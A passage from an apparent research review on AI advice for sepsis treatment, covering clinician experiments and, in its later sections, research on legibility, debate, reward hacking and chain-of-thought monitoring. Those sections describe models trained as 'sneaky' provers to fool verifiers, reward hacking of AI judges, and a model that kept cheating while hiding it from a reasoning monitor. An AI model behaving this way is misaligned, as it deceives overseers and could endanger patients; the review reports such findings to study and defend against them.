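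These explanations were weak. They listed the five features whose values were closest to the average for the patient's group, so a normal sodium reading could top the list just because most patients in the group had one. Several doctors commented that the features made no physiological sense. The experiment shows that this kind of explanation adds little influence, but a better one might add more.

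More influence on doctors would not necessarily be an improvement. The researchers had no standard for the correct dose, so a doctor who moved towards a harmful recommendation counted the same as one who moved towards a good one. Advice made treatment more uniform only when the suggested dose was lower than doctors would have chosen by themselves. When it was higher, their doses became more varied.

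After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor had followed the explained recommendations. Surveys of what clinicians want may therefore be a poor guide to what would influence them. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 79% of 57 acute-care clinicians said that understanding a program's output increased their trust in it, and seven of the 11 interviewed preferred recommendations linked to evidence. These answers are a good reason to test such evidence, but they don't show that it would lead to better treatment.

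### Dangerous advice at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients, choosing a dose of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

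The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the drug doses were far too high or too low. One of the unsafe recommendations was to greatly increase the vasopressor dose for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had high blood pressure.

The physicians stopped the unsafe advice in 83% of 76 trials. If we also count trials in which they asked for a senior opinion, the figure rises to 92%, which leaves about six trials in which dangerous advice would have gone ahead unchallenged. They stopped the safe advice in 29% of 152 trials. We need this second figure to interpret the first, since a physician who stopped everything would catch all the unsafe advice but would get no benefit from the program. (A physician could still have good reason to reject safe advice, because a safe dose is not always the best one.)

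The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and physicians would probably miss more errors if the errors were ordinary-sized. The question about stopping also did not measure all of the advice's influence. On average, physicians changed their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. However, the unsafe recommendations were further from the physicians' own doses, and relative to that distance, the influence of unsafe and safe advice did not differ significantly.

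Physicians asked for a second opinion on these decisions in 40% of trials before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked much more often than senior ones. An experiment that offered only "accept" and "reject" would have prevented many physicians from doing what they would do on a real ward.

Other people at the bedside can also affect the decision. In one unsafe trial for each physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. The nurse persuaded two of the 38 physicians, both junior, to let advice go ahead that they had intended to stop.

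Each recommendation came with four explanations:

- how much higher its Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- how the program expected the dose to change the patient's risk of dying soon
- the five features that contributed most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the program's training.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where physicians looked during the same experiment, using the 19 whose eye movements could be recorded. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eye holds still on one place. The screen with the advice received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanations received 94 and 75, respectively. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. In the full report on the experiment,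 Festor and colleagues add that physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

For each patient, the researchers used identical explanations with the safe dose and the unsafe one, so even a physician who read them closely could not have learned from a difference in the explanations which kind of recommendation she was looking at. The experiment was therefore not a fair test of whether explanations can protect doctors from bad advice.

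The physicians probably caught the unsafe doses by comparing them with the doses they had just chosen themselves. This check needs no evidence from the program. It works well when the error is large and the physician knows roughly what to give, but it is much less useful when she is unsure.

### A model that did worse in complex cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study so far. It first measured how good a program's advice was for complex patients, then tested what physicians did with it.

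The program compares a patient with the 100 most similar cases in its records. It groups those cases by the treatment given over the next four hours and recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest rate of death in hospital. The 12 treatments combine four levels of fluid management with three levels of vasopressor support. One of the fluid options is a diuretic, which removes fluid from the body.

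This method ranks treatments by predicted mortality, so the study did not test a policy trained to be justifiable. The method also has the weaknesses of evidence from past cases described above: doctors treat sicker patients differently, and small groups contain too few deaths to compare treatments reliably.

The researchers compared the program with the original doctors across 6,928 patients using weighted importance sampling, which has the weaknesses discussed earlier. They repeated the comparison for four groups of patients who were complex in different ways. As in the sepsis task, survival was worth 30 points more than death.

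| Patients | Program's value minus doctors' value | Change in this advantage relative to the remaining patients |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | |
| Plausible treatments very different from one another | −1.43 | −4.83 (significant) |
| Abnormal readings in at least five body systems | −2.98 | −6.00 (significant) |
| At least four plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.78 (not significant) |
| High organ-failure score | +2.37 | −0.14 (not significant) |

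If survival accounted for all of the overall advantage, it would equal about ten percentage points of survival, which is large enough to make the estimate suspect. The advantage shrank significantly on two of the four measures of complexity. It hardly changed for patients with severe organ failure, so the difficulty seems to come more from conflicting signs than from severe illness. None of the negative values in the middle column was significantly below zero, so the program may have lost its advantage in complex cases without becoming worse than the doctors.

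### Three formats for imperfect advice

Sivaraman and colleagues then recruited 228 American critical-care physicians and wrote up six complex cases from real records. One patient was an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia, a blood pressure of 84/45 and worsening lungs, who already needed pure oxygen through a mask. Fluid might raise her blood pressure but make it harder for her to breathe.

Each physician treated between four and six of the patients, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments for each. They decided one case, picked at random, without advice. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats:

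- *Recommended Treatment* gave the single treatment with the lowest predicted mortality.
- *Options to Consider* gave the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted mortality.
- *Options to Avoid* gave between one and three treatments with the highest.

The researchers expected that the two lists would leave physicians more room to think for themselves and so protect them from poor advice.

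Five experienced specialists judged the decisions by rating every available treatment for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). They did not see the program's advice. A physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

| Format | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
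| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | |

No format produced significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. Recommended Treatment came closest to a significant difference, with an odds ratio of 1.69 and a p-value of 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. It did significantly better than Options to Avoid.

Even that difference calls for some caution. The researchers had preregistered an analysis of the full seven-point ratings, but later made the share of optimal choices their main measure because it was easier to interpret. In the preregistered analysis, Recommended Treatment had an odds ratio of 1.22 against no advice. It also did better than Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

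Still, physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. An optimal rate of 31.8% is roughly what we would expect if the recommendation was best for only two of the six patients. Ignoring it would have left them near the unaided rate of 47.1%. To see how the physicians used the recommendation, the researchers compared their choices with the recommended treatment on a grid with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other.

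Some of the influence was over-reliance. Physicians chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when unaided, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But many others chose an *adjacent* treatment, which matched the recommendation for one drug and differed by one step for the other. Adjacent choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise was not significant on its own.

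The researchers call this *advice adaptation*, and it resembles the negotiation in the 2023 study. For one patient, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to make the vasopressor conditional on how she responded to fluid. The program could not have recommended this, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional.

Adaptation worked well partly because, when the program's advice was poor, the best treatment often happened to be close to the recommended one. Adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further away. If the best treatment had been on the opposite side of the grid, moving towards the recommendation would have taken physicians further from the best treatment. Six cases are too few to tell how common each situation is, and the researchers designed this analysis after collecting the data.

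The two lists did not prevent over-reliance. When the Options to Consider list was poor, physicians chose a treatment from it 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without advice. When the Options to Avoid list included a treatment that the specialists rated highly, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Physicians' usability ratings did not differ significantly between the three formats, even though the share of optimal choices ranged from 42.9% to 56.3%, so the ratings would not have shown which format was better. But in their comments, some said it was frustrating to receive conflicting options with similar confidence, and 23 said they would prefer to know what to do instead of what to avoid.

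### How much the experts disagreed

Without advice, physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient. The specialists on the panel also disagreed. For 28 of the 88 treatments, their individual ratings differed by more than three points on the seven-point scale, and they had to settle those ratings by discussion.

Such disagreement is a serious problem for a judge trained on recorded doses, because each label comes from one doctor's choice. If eight doctors would have made eight different choices, the label depends largely on who was on duty. These six cases are harder than most, so the problem is probably smaller across the whole dataset.

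The panel's method would give a judge better labels than the recorded doses do, because the panel rates each treatment separately. For at least one patient, no treatment was rated above 5. Collecting such ratings for 240,000 decisions is impossible, but a few hundred cases would be enough to check whether a judge trained on doctors' doses agrees with specialists who have had time to deliberate.

### Evidence that lets people verify the answer

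Studies in other fields have also found that explanations often fail to improve decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) proposes a reason: an explanation helps a person and a program do better together than either could alone only if it lets the person verify the program's answer.

For example, if a program draws a route out of a maze, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze. A map of the areas that most influenced the program would not help them check, because it could look equally sensible whether or not the maze had a way out.

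The explanations in the sepsis studies were closer to the map of influential areas. A doctor could not use a feature ranking, a difference in Q or a mortality estimate to check that the dose was right. Fok and Weld's proposal therefore predicts the disappointing results, but the studies do not test it. A test would take the same advice and compare explanations that allow verification with ones that don't. The two 2023 studies also had no agreed standard for good decisions, so they could not show whether the explanations improved decisions.

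If Fok and Weld are right, the readings selected through debate should help doctors reject dangerous doses but do much less to help them choose between two reasonable ones. The doctor can verify all six readings on the chart, but this doesn't verify the dose, because its effects haven't happened yet. She can sometimes verify that a dose is wrong, though. For example, if the program recommends the maximum amount of fluid and one reading is a fluid balance of more than ten litres, that reading may be enough for her to refuse.

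### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that programs should stop leading with a recommendation. Under his proposal, *evaluative AI*, the person considers the possible options, and the program provides evidence for and against each. Miller is concerned that people who start from a recommendation think about whether to accept it instead of thinking about the problem, which can lead them to rely on it too much or reject it without good reason.

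With such a program, a doctor considering more fluid could ask about that option. The program might show low urine output and raised lactate as evidence for giving it, and nine litres of retained fluid as evidence against. She could then ask about a vasopressor and compare the two.

The Options to Consider format in the 2026 experiment also gave physicians several options, but the program chose which ones to list and gave no evidence for or against them beyond a ranking by predicted mortality. The format's poor results show that replacing one recommendation with a list is not enough, and they leave Miller's main idea untested.

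Other results from the experiment count somewhat against his concern about recommendations. Physicians who saw a single treatment were more likely than the others to report that the program had made them second-guess their plan, and their decisions were at least as good as the other groups'. If a doctor already has a view, a recommendation that conflicts with it may prompt her to think again.

An earlier project came closer to what Miller describes. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built several displays for the same kind of sepsis decision and asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while using them. In one display, the physician selected a treatment and saw how often similar patients had received it and how they had fared. Another had no recommendation and showed up to three features typical of similar patients and up to three that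 were unusual.

The researchers analysed what physicians said as they reasoned, and found that some information helped them resolve contradictions, for example, while other information helped them consider alternatives. There were only five or six decisions for each combination of patient and display. The study can help decide which kinds of evidence to test, but it can't establish that any of them improves treatment.

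Debate could supply the evidence that Miller's approach needs. The arguing agents can defend any pair of actions, so a doctor could name the two she was considering, and the program would not have to reveal which one the policy preferred. But the display would need care, because an arguing agent always produces its best three readings, even for a poor option. Showing three readings on each side could make a bad dose look nearly as well supported as a good one.

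### Designing a study of reviewers

To find out whether debate evidence helps doctors, researchers could build on these experiments:

1. Choose both routine and complex patients, including some for whom the policy departs from usual practice.
2. Before the study, have a panel of specialists rate every possible treatment for each patient without seeing the policy's advice.
3. Include a known share of bad advice. Some of it should be close to the best treatment and some far from it.
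4. Use the same arguing agents to select evidence for the good and bad advice.
5. Randomly assign each decision to one of three groups: no advice, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with debate evidence. Everyone should have the full chart.
6. Let doctors accept the advice, change either drug, reject it or ask for a senior opinion.
7. Compare the ratings of the treatments they choose, separately for good and bad advice.

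The fourth step avoids the main weakness of the eye-tracking study. Arguing agents might produce a persuasive case for a dangerous dose, and researchers can detect this only if doctors see the evidence the agents would actually select.

The unaided group is essential because advice can make decisions worse. Comparing only the other two groups might show that evidence improves on a recommendation alone, even if doctors would have done better with neither. If the evidence helps, a further experiment could test whether the debate itself contributed anything by replacing the debate readings with six random ones, or with six chosen by an agent that had no opponent.

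Researchers should not measure success by agreement with the program. In the 2026 experiment, decisions would have been much worse if doctors had always agreed with the single recommendation. Usefulness ratings are also a poor measure, since they did not predict influence on doses, attention to explanations or the quality of decisions. Researchers can still collect them to learn what doctors find confusing.

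If the true rates were 47.1% without advice and 56.3% with it, a study like this would need about 460 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2026 experiment had 225 unaided decisions, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of that size. Three groups of 460 would require about 345 doctors making four decisions each, and in practice more doctors, because decisions by the same doctor or about the same patient are not independent.

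Researchers would also have to decide whether doctors should choose a dose before they see the advice. Asking them to choose first shows how each doctor's decision changes, as it did in the simulated ward. But it also gives doctors a dose of their own to compare with the program's, which may have protected those in the simulated ward from dangerous advice. If the hospital's screen will show the recommendation immediately, the study should too, and it should measure the effect by comparing groups of doctors.

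## Justifications that a language-model agent writes itself

The agents in the sepsis debates can mislead a doctor only by leaving things out, because every reading they show comes from the patient's record. A language model can also make false claims, because it writes its reasons as text. To defend giving a patient more fluid, it might write that his urine output has fallen to 15 millilitres an hour, that his lungs are clear, and that most patients with sepsis need fluid early on. The doctor can look up the first claim. The second may be invented if nobody has listened to his lungs. The third is true but irrelevant for a man who has already retained nine litres.

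Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If the reward depends on whether a reader approves, a convincing mistake gets the same reward as a correct answer. Nobody can list all the paragraphs a model might write, so a computer can't check them all, as it could with the seven million sets of six readings.

### Training a model to write checkable answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training a language model for accuracy alone can make its answers harder to check. They trained a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility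 of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution *legible* if a reader can verify whether it is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. Legibility is therefore a property of justifications, and a legible solution may still be a poor explanation. To train for it, they had a large model, the *prover*, write solutions for a *verifier* with about a thousandth of its computing power in training. Each round had two phases:

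1. Train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover against this verifier. The prompt assigns it either a "helpful" role, which rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a "sneaky" role, which rewards incorrect solutions that do so.

The most successful version of the prover's reward was

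reward = c · h · V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

Here V′ is the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role. The value of c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and h is +1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky one. An incorrect solution with a V′ of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful role. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role, so the helpful prover has to be convincing as well as correct.

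The misleading solutions from one round become training data for the next verifier, so the same trick soon stops working. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one problem, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early misleading solution set up the calculation correctly but gave five times nine as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, and every calculation after that was correct.

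The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. The contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that errors that fool a small model tend to fool people too. That finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed.

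OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a *legibility tax*. The method also requires a known correct answer for every training problem, which a hospital does not have for sepsis doses.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could write the justification. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single prover trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this prover had no space to work on a problem before writing its proof, which may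 account for part of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than faithfulness as used so far, because the translator can reach the same answer by an entirely different argument. When the solver is wrong, the translator is supposed to present the same wrong answer, and the reader has to rely on the verifier to reject it.

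### Debate before a weaker judge

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a doctor who reads one program's argument for one dose is in what debate researchers call *consultancy*. A single model argues for an answer, and a less capable judge decides whether to accept it. In earlier experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate.

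Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared the two on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The language-model judges in this table had no belief written into their prompts:

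| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant) |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% (significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

The human result is encouraging but weaker than the title suggests. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80. With groups of that size, chance could easily produce the nine-point difference between their final scores. The debate group improved more partly because it started lower, and it finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

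People's confidence was more informative here than in the study of game-playing agents. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with people who went on to discuss the question in groups. The combined group was right 61.3% of the time after the debate, and 75.0% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident.

Debate sometimes strengthened language models' false beliefs. When the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. With a true belief in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. This pattern resembles belief bias in people, but it varied between models. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate.

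*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Unlike the sepsis agents, the critic did not have to defend an assigned side. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

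In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. One of their judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. When it had a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits the idea that evidence helps people when they can verify it.

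Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. The critic's first message accounted for all of the improvement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This may not hold in medicine, because the judges in these experiments could test a program on an example or compare a puzzle's rule with its grid, while a doctor can't test a dose before giving it. If it did hold, a doctor might need only the recommended dose and one independent objection to it.

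### Training against a critic

A critic might also be useful during training, when the judge's verdict becomes a reward and the model has many chances to learn what mistakes the judge makes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with hard maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A model wrote a solution, and a smaller, fixed model judged whether the final answer was correct.

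Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write incorrect solutions that the judge accepted. This is single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If the judge gave the solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The accuracy of the judge's verdicts then held roughly steady for much longer.

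Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model that learned from the true answers. The peaks with and without the critic differ only slightly. It matters more that accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, because researchers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless designers restrict the players. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The word limit also excludes some valid objections that take more than 150 words to explain.

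Even successful training of this kind doesn't ensure good justifications. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a solution that reached the right answer by a faulty argument would deserve full marks.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This can fail when a debater splits a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find the false one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

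Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. The debater can divide whichever range the opponent challenges again.

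A medical argument could have the same structure. A program might defend a dose with forty statements about the patient, the drug and the published trials. An experienced doctor may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake in the time she has.

One remedy is to make the debater write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the opponent's job. In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent doesn't have to find the false part:

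1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

After an initial reward for agreeing with the estimator's first guess, the prover receives in each round

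reward = w · d · (z − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion. The prover sets d to +1 to mark p as too low, −1 to mark it as too high and 0 to mark it as about right. In the last round, z is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the program draws answers to the subclaims from the estimator's probabilities, and z is 1 if the larger claim would hold with those answers and 0 if it would not. The weight w increases towards the last round, so the person's verdict counts most. The estimator receives the opposite reward.

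In the prime number example, the estimator can assign probabilities as if exactly one of the four claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a probability of 75%, although the probability that all four are true is zero. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random that a person could eventually check, and challenges the 75% as too low. It would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 the fourth time, which averages to zero. To gain on average, it would have to know where the factor is. The prover therefore can no longer win with the tangled argument, even though nobody has found the flaw.

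Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computation. Their proof that an honest prover can win requires its argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · ε

where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, so a 5% doubt about every step can become a 50% doubt about the conclusion. By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are. A case for a vasopressor that rests on several independent signs would be more stable than one in which a single mistaken reading reverses the conclusion.

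If all the arguments for a true claim are unstable, the honest prover may lose. The researchers accept this as the safer kind of error, but this error would rule out some correct treatment decisions that depend on a long chain of inference.

The honest prover's guaranteed expected payoff could be hard to detect in training. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d now stands for the number of layers in the argument, so with a ρ of 10 and three layers it is one ten-thousandth of a point. The computation the estimator may need also grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim at a step. The work is purely theoretical, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

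### Reasons tied to sources

A designer can make false statements easier to catch by requiring each reason to cite something the reader can open. In several debate experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and software checked their quotations against the text. Debate did better than consultancy in this setting, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Elasky and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit therefore came from finding relevant passages.

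A genuine quotation can still mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Logs can also be accurate but misleading. If a programming agent writes that its code passed every test, a reviewer can confirm this in the log of the test run, but the log won't show that the tests were too easy.

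*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes arranging the reasons in a graph of arguments that support or attack one another. A language model writes the arguments and links each one to the passage it came from. A separate program, the solver, then works out which arguments to accept. Under one common rule, an argument is accepted if every argument attacking it has been rejected, and rejected if an accepted argument attacks it.

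In their medical example, the program recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and because the drug treats that condition effectively. The doctor knows of a reason not to give this patient the drug and adds it as an attack on the second argument. Since nothing attacks her argument, it is accepted and the second argument is rejected, which may change the recommendation. If a pharmacist then found that the doctor's objection came from another patient's notes, he could attack it in turn, and the second argument would support the drug again.

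This lets a reviewer contest a decision, as was needed in the lending examples. The doctor who sees a head injury can add it to a graph, but not to the fixed readings on the sepsis display. The graph also shows her exactly which argument her objection defeats, which a page of prose would not.

A graph is also faithful in one respect, because the solver calculates the recommendation from the arguments in it. But the graph doesn't show why the language model wrote these arguments and omitted others, so a reader can't tell from it whether an irrelevant detail influenced that choice. The link to a source confirms only that the passage exists, and the reader still has to judge whether it supports the argument.

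Vasileiou and colleagues set out a research agenda and report no experiment of their own. They ask whether inspecting and correcting a graph will take longer than working without one. This is a serious concern for a doctor with a minute or two, since every objection she adds takes time to write. The approach may be better suited to decisions that allow hours of discussion, such as a treatment plan for the coming week, than to a dose she must approve now.

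### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their working, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this text accurately records how the model decided. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Like the deletion test, this method first establishes what affected the decision, then compares that with the stated reasons.

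When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Rewarding correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models were trained on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward, they learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

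Rewarding or penalising a model for its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a programming model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on a task. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues had raised a similar concern about training a chain of thought to be legible. This is another reason to avoid training the chain of thought directly and to have a second model write the justification.

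The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's September 2026 account of GPT-6 Astra describes reduced *monitorability*, meaning that someone reading the model's reasoning is less able to tell what the model is doing.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, so that omission may be poor evidence of what it would leave out on harder tasks. If a model needs to work something out in writing, it has to leave a trace of it. When METR repeated the experiment with clues that took several steps of calculation to use, the models' reasoning almost always revealed when they had used them.

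A sepsis program's written reasoning might therefore reveal an error in calculating the patient's fluid balance, which an engineer could correct. It would be less likely to reveal a simple influence, such as a dose that a senior doctor had suggested in the notes. The doctor might then take the program's recommendation as independent support for that dose when the program had only repeated it.
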